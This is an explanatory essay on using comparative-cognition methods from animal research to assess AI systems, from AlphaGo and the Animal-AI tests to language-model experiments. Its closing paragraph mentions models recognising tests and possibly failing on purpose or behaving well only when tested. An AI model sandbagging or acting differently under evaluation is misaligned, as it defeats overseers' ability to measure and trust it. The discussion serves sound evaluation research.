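Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves, and there are about 10^170 legal positions, so no computer can examine them all. AlphaGo narrows the search with two neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted during training.

The policy network proposes promising moves. DeepMind trained it on 28.4 million positions from games between strong human players until it could predict the player's next move 56% of the time. It then played 30 million games against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted its weights to make winning more likely. The value network estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game, because a network trained on many positions from the same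 game had memorised the outcomes and did badly on new positions.

During a match, AlphaGo uses these networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations by simulating games. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows existing branches of the tree. At each branch the program takes the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

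Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the probability the policy network assigns to it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. If P is 0.4, the bonus u is proportional to 0.4 before the first try but to only 0.05 after seven, so the program also explores moves it has tried less often. At the end of the branch, the program adds a new position and evaluates it both with the value network and by quickly playing the game out to a win or loss. It then updates the averages for every move on the path. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, because a few lucky simulations can inflate an average.

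Halina credits AlphaGo with mental scenario building because it simulates moves before committing to one. A simulation may show that a promising move loses, and the bonus for neglected moves extends the search beyond the moves that training favors. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls organisms that test their hypotheses internally "Popperian creatures", and AlphaGo fits his description.

Halina does not credit AlphaGo with domain-general understanding. Its input represents only a standard Go board. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corners gets extra points. A human player can adapt to this rule after hearing it, but AlphaGo cannot. AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, has the same limitation. DeepMind can retrain the same algorithm for each game, but what the algorithm learns in one game does not transfer to another.

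Halina concludes that AlphaGo is creative, but that it produces new, surprising and valuable results through a process unlike the one found in animals. She also sees a compelling case that it achieved what Boden calls transformational creativity, which changes how people conceive of a problem. Its narrowness may have helped, because it was not bound by the proverbs and standard sequences that help people learn Go but can also cause functional fixedness.

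### Does tree search deserve the name?

One reason for doubt is that the description fits too many programs. Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also examined moves before playing them, and a simple noughts-and-crosses program can do the same. AlphaGo searches far more selectively than Deep Blue did, which makes it better at looking ahead but not obviously different in kind.

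AlphaGo also has an advantage over ravens, because DeepMind gave it the rules of Go. A simulated stone therefore has exactly the effect a real one would, and the program only has to estimate how play will continue. A raven that imagines pulling a string has to know that the string will stay under its foot. Halina herself notes that testing hypotheses about the world takes some understanding of how it works. In an animal, then, good scenario building depends on the understanding that AlphaGo lacks.

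It is also unclear how much of AlphaGo's creativity comes from the search. Engineers can switch the search off and measure how well the program plays without it, which researchers cannot do with a raven. The policy network alone won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur program, and much of its training strengthened whatever led to wins. In the abstract of a talk in *Creativity and AI*, Halina (2020) attributes AlphaGo's ability to transform a conceptual space to "something akin to instrumental conditioning" (also called operant conditioning) and does not mention tree search. The article gives the search a larger role. The two accounts are compatible, since conditioning could supply good habits that the search then corrects.

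The term "mental scenario building" is fair if it means only that the program simulates actions before choosing one, and Halina needs no more than that to call tree search analogous to mental planning. In that sense it is a modest achievement, and domain-general understanding has to account for most of the difference between a raven and a Go program. Researchers dispute whether string-pulling ravens have much of that understanding.

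### Animal tests for artificial agents

Halina also helped to develop a way of giving animal tests to AI systems directly. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes 300 tasks in 12 categories, each with three slightly different versions. The tasks take place in a simulated 3D arena with realistic physics. The agent receives an image of what is in front of it, can move forwards or backwards and turn, and gets rewards for reaching coloured spheres that stand for food. It passes if its total reward exceeds a threshold.

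The designers had to adapt some animal experiments. An experimenter who offers an ape two plates can end the trial as soon as it picks one, but nobody can intervene in the arena this way. The designers therefore put the agent on a raised platform that it can leave but not climb again, which makes its choice final. To test delayed gratification, they put a green sphere within easy reach while yellow ones roll slowly towards the agent. Touching the green sphere ends the trial, so the agent gets the full reward only if it waits and collects the yellow ones first.

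In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, about 60 teams trained agents without seeing the tests. They knew which objects could appear and could submit an agent to find out how many tests it passed. Hiding the tests served the same purpose as giving a crow an unfamiliar puzzle. For comparison, the organisers wrote a simple program that moves towards the colours of food and away from those of harmful objects. The table gives the percentage of tests passed by this program and by the entries that beat it overall.

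| Category | Simple program | Average entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory tasks | 56.7 | 61.0 | 75.6 |
| Y-mazes | 72.5 | 76.3 | 88.4 |
| Detours | 0.0 | 17.5 | 31.1 |
| Radial mazes | 7.4 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Spatial elimination | 0.0 | 14.3 | 25.9 |
| Delayed gratification | 32.1 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| Support and gravity | 40.7 | 30.6 | 44.4 |
| Object permanence | 0.0 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
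| Numerosity | 41.1 | 40.7 | 50.0 |
| Tool use | 0.8 | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| Changed colours and surprises | 26.7 | 35.0 | 54.4 |
| Lights going out | 28.9 | 40.5 | 57.8 |

The simple program is a useful control. It passes 41% of the numerosity tests just by adding up coloured pixels, so the same score from an agent is not good evidence that the agent grasps number. The average entry did worse than the simple program on support and gravity, partly because many agents failed to recognise food in the upper half of their view. Crosby and colleagues discovered this when they looked at the agents' behaviour. The agents had probably trained mostly with food on the ground.

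Denys Makoviichuk won the Animal-AI Olympics with an agent called Trrrrr, ahead of Ironbar and Sirius, according to GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*. The organisers' website, which sorts the tests more finely, lists Trrrrr as passing all 9 T-maze tests, 16 of 30 delayed-gratification tests and 12 of 36 detour tests. The best agent on tool use passed 10 of 90. Makoviichuk trained Trrrrr by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, and added a small reward for moving upwards, so the agent sought out ramps. An observer who did not know this could easily credit it with a plan, as with Morgan's dog at the gate.

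### Agents against children

The organisers had assumed people would find these tasks easy. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) wanted to check this, because researchers often overestimate what humans can do. Bending a wire into a hook, for example, looks simple, but children don't do it reliably without prompting until they are 8 to 10 years old.

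They compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents from the competition. The children played 40 of the tasks as an online game, four from each of ten levels of difficulty. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the agents earned 34%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the first two levels, which tested reaching food and choosing between visible rewards. Children did better on the other eight. On the obstacle level, a randomly chosen agent would outscore a randomly chosen child only about 3% of the time, counting ties as half. Both groups did poorly on tool use, though at least six children solved each task.

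The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions, and they had years of experience with solid objects. But they were handicapped by having to steer with a keyboard. Older children did not clearly do better than younger ones, but children who often played joystick games tended to perform alike, so the scores partly reflect practice with games.

The agents' mistakes reveal more than their average scores, as supporters of signature testing would expect. Ironbar and Trrrrr had almost the same total, which put both at the 22nd percentile of the children. But on the easiest level Ironbar was at the 97th percentile and Trrrrr at the 46th. On the level with changed colours, Ironbar fell to the 1st percentile and Trrrrr to the 18th. The agents as a group also did much worse on a simple navigation task when the walls and floor had unusual colours. Voudouris and colleagues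 suggest that the agents relied on shortcuts. Trrrrr could also reach food inside a Y-shaped fence but failed when it started inside the fence. This is weaker evidence, because finding a way out may be a different problem from finding a way in.

### Newer agents and language models

A later version of the environment has buttons, food dispensers and a way to freeze the agent at the start so that it can watch food disappear before it moves. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, used it to recreate the operant chamber, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food. Dreamer-v3, a learning agent that builds a model of its surroundings, learned to press the button. It did better when it began training right in front of the button and then started from gradually further away, much as animal trainers shape behaviour in steps. Agents using PPO, the learning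 algorithm behind Trrrrr, did no better than chance. On a simpler foraging task, Dreamer-v3's scores did not differ significantly from those of a hand-written program that heads for any food it detects, so a high score on that task is little evidence of a sophisticated process.

Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the 40 tasks the children had done to three language models that could also take in images (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro). At each turn, a model received a picture, wrote down its reasoning and gave commands to move or turn. The models passed some tasks on the first two levels and few after that. They never did better than the ten best competition agents, and children outperformed them throughout. Showing them a worked example made no notable difference.

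These failures are hard to interpret. A model saw nothing while its commands were running, so one that turned all the way around would miss food to its side. Models often lined up with the food and narrowly missed it. They had at most 30 sets of commands per task and, unlike the children, could not learn from one task to the next. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of steering may have outweighed the reasoning the tasks were meant to test. The models also date from mid-2024, so their scores don't indicate how the much stronger models of late 2026 would perform.

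### What models can do for the study of animals

Researchers can also use AI to explain how animals think. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Halina presents AlphaGo's tree search as a way to understand how an animal might build mental scenarios. She also describes a computer model of how people predict the movement of objects. It works like the physics software in video games, and it reproduces people's illusions and biases as well as their correct predictions.

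Computational modelling is still fairly rare in animal research. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina reported in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* (2024) that 75 of 319 researchers surveyed used it. They expect the share to grow, partly because models can suggest explanations that nobody had considered.

Their main example concerns scrub jays, which often move their food to a new hiding place if another bird was present when they hid it. The jay may understand that the other bird saw the food and might steal it, or it may have learned to associate onlookers with theft. Elske van der Vaart and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2012. In their simulation, onlookers raise a bird's stress, and stress makes it hide and re-hide food more often. The simulated birds behaved like real jays in the laboratory, without any theory of mind or learning about thieves. This match shows that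 stress could explain the behaviour. By the standard that Halina applied to behaviour reading, the match is evidence for that explanation only if the model also predicts results that researchers did not use to build it.

A model can also fit the data without showing which explanation is right. Johanni Brea and colleagues (2023) simulated birds that replay past events in their minds and birds that merely associate places and times with states such as hunger. Both models matched what real birds do. But the researchers had to define each explanation precisely enough to simulate it, which makes it easier to look for experiments where the two would predict different behavior.

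Voudouris and colleagues argue that a mathematical model need not be simple. Brea's mental-replay model, for example, is as formal as its associative rival but describes a richer process. Some researchers assume that formal models must be simple, perhaps because the best-known ones in the field describe associative learning. An everyday explanation such as "the jay knows it was watched" may seem simple only because people find it easy to understand. Formal models do leave things out, though. One study of cockatoos opening a puzzle box represented removing a metal disc, a complicated job for beak and claws, as a single yes-or-no variable. Voudouris and colleagues recommend stating what each model omits and asking whether the omission matters for the question at hand.

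### The older verdicts in 2026

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, published in 2023, calls the problem of building a machine with domain-general intelligence or "common sense" elusive. General-purpose models have since made that out of date, at least as a description of what machines can do. By late 2026 a single model could write software, prove theorems and answer questions on most subjects, whereas AlphaGo could not handle an extra rule about corners. Breadth alone does not show that a model has the domain-general understanding Halina had in mind, because training on a very wide range of material could produce the same breadth without it. Go variants were a good test for AlphaGo because they were clearly outside its training.

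We can recognize a product as clearly creative without knowing what process produced it. For example, an AI system might prove a famous mathematical conjecture using a construction that is completely new to specialists who have worked on the conjecture for years.

A new construction that settles a famous problem is creative by Boden's definition, because it is novel, valuable and, few would deny, surprising. It may also be transformational, if it changes how mathematicians approach other problems. But the correctness of the proof doesn't show how the system found it. The system may have tried and discarded many constructions, as AlphaGo does with moves, or adapted an idea from another branch of mathematics. To find out, researchers would need a record of its failed attempts, and tests on related problems where the same construction works only after a change. Similar evidence, such as Betty's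 use of the wrong end of the wire, cast doubt on her understanding of hooks.

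## Do these methods carry over to language models?

Halina wants to know how best to understand non-human minds, "whether those of animals or artificial systems", but none of the selected publications on her University of Cambridge page mentions language models in its title. Her most relevant paper, a short article about vocabulary, came out more than three years before ChatGPT. Other people have done most of the work applying her field's methods to language models.

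### Words that carry moral weight

AI researchers borrow many words from psychology, mostly without harm. "Memory" has separate technical meanings in computing and psychology, so few readers confuse them, and "learning" is broad enough to cover machines without dispute. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) worry about what they call rich psychological terms, such as "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind". Cognitive scientists still argue about when these terms apply to animals, so an AI researcher who uses them casually skips a debate that has produced useful standards of evidence.

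Many rich terms are also what philosophers call thick concepts, which, like "cruel", both describe and evaluate. An engineer who calls a program an "intrinsically motivated agent" may be describing only where its reward signal comes from, but a reader could conclude that the program has desires and perhaps moral responsibility. Shevlin and Halina feared that such misunderstandings would lead to moral panics, bad laws and cuts in funding when the technology disappointed people. They also thought machines might soon literally have some of the capacities these terms describe, which would make it harder for readers to tell whether a researcher meant a term literally.

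Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina recommend that AI researchers either meet the standards of evidence that psychologists apply to animals or coin new terms. In 2019, image-recognition programs outperformed people at reading some medical scans, yet tiny changes to a picture could cause them to make mistakes no person would make. A new word for this mixture of strengths and weaknesses might be more informative than "perception". Halina's later article on AlphaGo instead keeps an existing word, "creative", and defines it before applying it.

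Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest a simpler remedy: putting "functional" in front of the rich term. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to pups that are too young to hunt, and biologists call this functional teaching because nobody knows whether the adults represent what the pups know. Likewise, a language model that passes tests about other people's beliefs could be said to have "functional theory of mind". The qualifier is accurate, but headlines could easily omit it, which would bring back the rich term's moral associations.

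The 2019 article's example of good practice is ToMnet, a neural network that Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues built in 2018 to predict how agents would move around a simple grid. It learned only from watching agents behave, and it passed a false-belief test, which requires predicting what an agent will do when its information is out of date. Shevlin and Halina say that psychologists would call this behaviour reading. They think ToMnet showed that behaviour reading is enough to pass traditional tests, which nobody could show with an animal whose learning history is not fully known.

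That conclusion may be too quick, because knowing that ToMnet's training data contained only behaviour does not tell us what the network came to represent. If it formed and used an internal variable that tracks other agents' cognitive states, it reads minds by the definition Halina used in 2015. Researchers would have to examine the network's internal workings to find out whether it did.

### "It's just a next-token predictor"

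Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a huge collection of text. Learning that "morning" often follows "good" takes little more than counting. But Lupyan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that with a large enough model and collection, this training produces a model whose language nobody can reliably distinguish from a person's.

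Some critics reply that such a model is "just a next-token predictor" and therefore cannot think or understand. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call this kind of argument "Justaism", a label they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They answer that by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers", because evolution selected humans for reproductive success. Their comparison illustrates that a simple objective can produce a complicated system.

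Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that evolution may have had advantages, such as a richer environment and competition for resources. But text also comes from people with aims, and a model that captures those aims should predict the text better. For instance, the next line of a negotiation is easier to predict with some idea of what each side wants. Developers also train most models further with human feedback and rewards for correct answers, so models have often learned to do more than predict text. None of this shows that language models think, and Hussain and colleagues leave that question open.

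Henry Shevlin, Halina's co-author in 2019, has since written a paper with Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street against similar debunking arguments. The podcast episode *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* covers the Moses illusion. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. If people can make such mistakes and still have understanding, a similar mistake does not show that a language model lacks it.

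The next-token argument resembles a pseudo-null, although Hussain and colleagues do not mention the concept. Everyone agrees that language models predict tokens, just as everyone agrees that animals learn by association. Critics treat this agreement as a reason to accept the modest account until someone disproves it, but no statistical test supports making that account the default.

The "next-token predictor" argument is in one way weaker than the behaviour-reading hypothesis, which is about what happens inside a chimpanzee and is therefore an alternative to mindreading. "Next-token predictor" describes only a training objective and a form of output. A model could predict the next token of a proof by working out the proof, so the description is compatible with reasoning and no test result could count against it.

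The idea that training to predict text has a lasting effect on a model becomes useful once someone derives a prediction from it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote. If the idea is right, a model should make more mistakes when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if the task is otherwise equivalent. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4, a model from 2023, without having to assume that it could not reason.

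Another testable rival explanation is what Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data. If this is right, the model should fail on problems unlike anything in that data. But approximate retrieval has the same weakness as unlimited associative learning, because it can explain every success if a critic may stretch "similar" as far as necessary.

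### Controls for a language model

Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. He could do it when his trainer was absent, so it did not seem to be a hoax. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans answered incorrectly when the questioner did not know the answer or stood where Hans could not see their face. Questioners were giving away the answer with tiny involuntary movements, and Hans was responding to them.

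Chimpanzees in a 1967 study picked the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time, but control tests showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose. In 2008, Bodily and colleagues found that pigeons memorised the answers when a matching task used 24 images but switched to a general rule when it used up to 768. A language model's very broad training might similarly favour general rules, but a model can also memorise far more than a pigeon.

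Rane and colleagues used transitive inference, which is inferring that A is bigger than C from the facts that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, to show what such controls can reveal about a language model. They tested only GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In their first experiment, each prompt listed six comparisons linking seven items in order, and the model had to identify which of two items ranked higher. The researchers varied the wording ("bigger than" or ">") and the items, because neither should affect the answers of a system that uses the logic of the relation.

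The preprint of *Position* reports 97% accuracy when the items were animals in their true order of size and 92% when they were random strings of characters. Accuracy fell to 78% when the prompt reversed the animals' order, describing small animals as bigger than large ones. The model then had to override what it learned about animals in training as well as make transitive inferences. People also find it difficult to set aside what they know, and Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that the content of an argument affects language models' reasoning much as it affects people's. The score for random strings is the better measure of transitive inference, and it is fairly good.

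GPT-4o also did better when the two items were further apart in the order. Humans, pigeons and macaques show the same symbolic distance effect, finding B versus F easier than B versus D. A system that worked through the chain one link at a time should show the opposite, because each extra link adds a chance for error. The pattern is evidence against step-by-step deduction, but it is compatible with several other mechanisms.

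The second experiment copied a standard animal task. The model saw pairs of unrelated words, chose one and was told "correct" or "incorrect". If the words are labelled A to G, A was correct when paired with B, B when paired with C, and so on up to F and G. After 60 training trials, the model had to choose between words it had never seen together, such as B and F. The researchers left A and G out of this test because A had always been correct and G always incorrect, so a subject could get those right just by remembering past rewards. GPT-4o learned each training pair within three to five trials but scored only 40% on the new pairs, which the preprint treats as chance.

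The researchers conclude that GPT-4o lacked a generalisable ability to make transitive inferences. A weaker conclusion is safer, because the model was never told in the training trials that the words form a single order, so it may not have treated the task as one that required inference. The researchers also ran the task only ten times.

The comparison with animals is complicated too, because animals may pass this task without reasoning. B might seem more attractive because it has appeared alongside A, which was always rewarded. Allen (2006) notes that researchers have refined associative accounts to fit the simple laboratory task, but it is unclear how well these accounts extend to, say, a primate group with scores of ranked members. A laboratory at Drake University found that damage to the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, impaired performance only in pigeons that were not relying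 on past rewards, so pigeons evidently have more than one way to pass. GPT-4o may have failed because it lacked the pigeons' associative process, in which case its failure would be little evidence of whether it could reason.

Rane and colleagues also recommend Morgan's Canon, which they read as a preference for the simplest explanation. The objections to that reading apply to language models as well. Rane and colleagues' experiments do not depend on the Canon, because reversing the animals or removing the word "bigger" tests a specific alternative explanation.

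### When the test causes the failure

Early studies suggested that dogs do not understand that hidden objects still exist. Experimenters put a reward in a container, moved the container out of sight, removed the reward and left it hidden, then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often searched in the wrong place. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, explain that the container distracted the dogs, so they followed it instead of the reward. Other tasks now suggest that dogs keep track of hidden objects.

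They compare this with language models that made mistakes when adding large numbers. A model receives text as tokens, and a long number may be split across several of them. If the software splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, but 234567 becomes 234 and 567. Digits with the same place value are then in different positions within their groups, which makes the numbers harder to add. Splitting from the right turns the longer number into 1, 234 and 567, so the groups line up. In a 2024 study, this change greatly improved models' arithmetic.

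Researchers can use this result to tell whether an arithmetic error reflects a limitation of the input or of the model. They can change how the number is split while keeping the sum the same, and if the errors disappear, the model could do the sum. The result does not show that every arithmetic error comes from the input.

Asking a model questions can also lead researchers to underestimate its abilities. In 2024, Hu and Frank found that some small language models did poorly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical, even though the probabilities they assigned to sentences distinguished good grammar from bad. Mitchell uses this to illustrate the difference between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a particular test.

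Mitchell's group found that scores can both overstate and understate a model's ability on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. They tested OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models that were among the best in 2025. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, and had to give both the answer and the rule. When their answer was right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In some of the other cases, the rule was wrong and the answer was right by luck. When the models received pictures instead, they usually answered wrongly, but sometimes they had stated the right rule and only got a detail such as the grid's size wrong.

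Some of the models' unintended rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours. People never saw these numbers, so the designers regarded them as irrelevant. Nothing obvious in a model's input shows that they are, so a rule that uses the numbers and fits every example is a reasonable solution to the puzzle the model received. But the rule won't work on a version with different numbers, so researchers still need to know when a model is using it.

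### Where the comparison with animals weakens

Animal researchers try to find problems that the animal has never met. A language model's training data may include the test, the answers and a paper explaining what a pass would mean. Researchers applying Halina's method to language models therefore need new problems and must keep replacing them after publication. Mitchell and Martha Lewis made new versions of puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" by rearranging the alphabet or replacing its letters with symbols. People solved the new versions about as well as the originals, but GPT-3 and several later GPT models did substantially worse.

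Training on human text causes a deeper problem for signature testing. If a pigeon and a person make the same unusual mistake, they may well share a process, because the pigeon can't have learned the mistake from human text. A language model that says Moses took two of each animal might share the human lapse, or it might be reproducing what people write. Human-like errors are therefore weaker evidence of a shared process in a language model than in an animal. The symbolic distance effect is less affected by this problem, because people seldom write down their mistakes about the order of random strings. Errors that people do not make, such as those caused by splitting numbers into tokens, are still informative.

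These patterns can also change quickly. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that human-like reasoning biases had emerged in language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. A finding about rooks should last, but a signature found in one model may not hold for its successor.

Replication is easier with language models than with animals. Boyle doubted that two groups of chimpanzees with different upbringings belong to the same population, but researchers who have a model's weights can test exactly the same subject again. They can also change one word of the task and start each trial with the model having no memory of the last. Seed and colleagues could not make Guillem forget the other tubes before giving him the fourth. However, a company that controls a model can alter or withdraw it before anyone repeats the experiment.

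Language models also share no ancestry with us. Sober's argument that related species probably share mechanisms gives researchers some reason to expect associative learning in rooks, but it cannot support any account of a language model. Halina's objection to default explanations still applies and is, if anything, stronger here, because shared ancestry doesn't support the modest explanation either.

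Similar abilities can arise without a shared origin. Halina explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that cuttlefish and scrub jays, whose lineages separated over 550 million years ago, may have evolved episodic-like memory independently because they faced similar problems. Learning to predict what people write might likewise produce some human-like processes in language models, but researchers would have to show this for each process.

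Ancestry matters more for consciousness. In a 2025 article for Selwyn College, Halina describes growing support for the view that consciousness evolved early, about 540 to 485 million years ago, and may extend to insects and octopuses. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts an early origin but thinks it counts against conscious AI. He argues that experience depends on fine-grained activity in living cells, where molecules move at random in water, and that silicon chips cannot reproduce this activity. He allows that AI could match broader functions such as problem solving. Halina reports his argument without saying whether she agrees.

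The greatest advantage of language models as subjects is that researchers can record every internal value, change one and see how the model's behaviour changes. Halina has called for more use of neuroscience in the study of animal minds, and this kind of experiment extends her method. Researchers could, for example, look for a variable that tracks what another agent has seen, and check whether changing it alters the model's predictions about that agent. They would still need behavioural tests, because the variable might instead track the direction of the agent's gaze. To find out which it tracks, they would have to use situations in which the agent looks towards an object but cannot see it.

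Shevlin and Halina had already warned against expecting too much from this access. Engineers may not understand the networks they build, and cognitive scientists still disagree about how theory of mind works in adult humans. Until cognitive scientists know more about the human mechanism, a complete description of a model's mechanism would not show that it should also be called theory of mind.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and developers have reported signs of this in their own models. This has a limited effect on tests of ability, because recognising a test doesn't give a model an ability it lacks, though the model might fail on purpose. Tests of how a model tends to behave are more vulnerable. Clever Hans relied on a questioner who knew the answer, so Pfungst could remove the cue by using one who didn't. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, researchers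 have to remove whatever gives the test away, and they may not know what that is.
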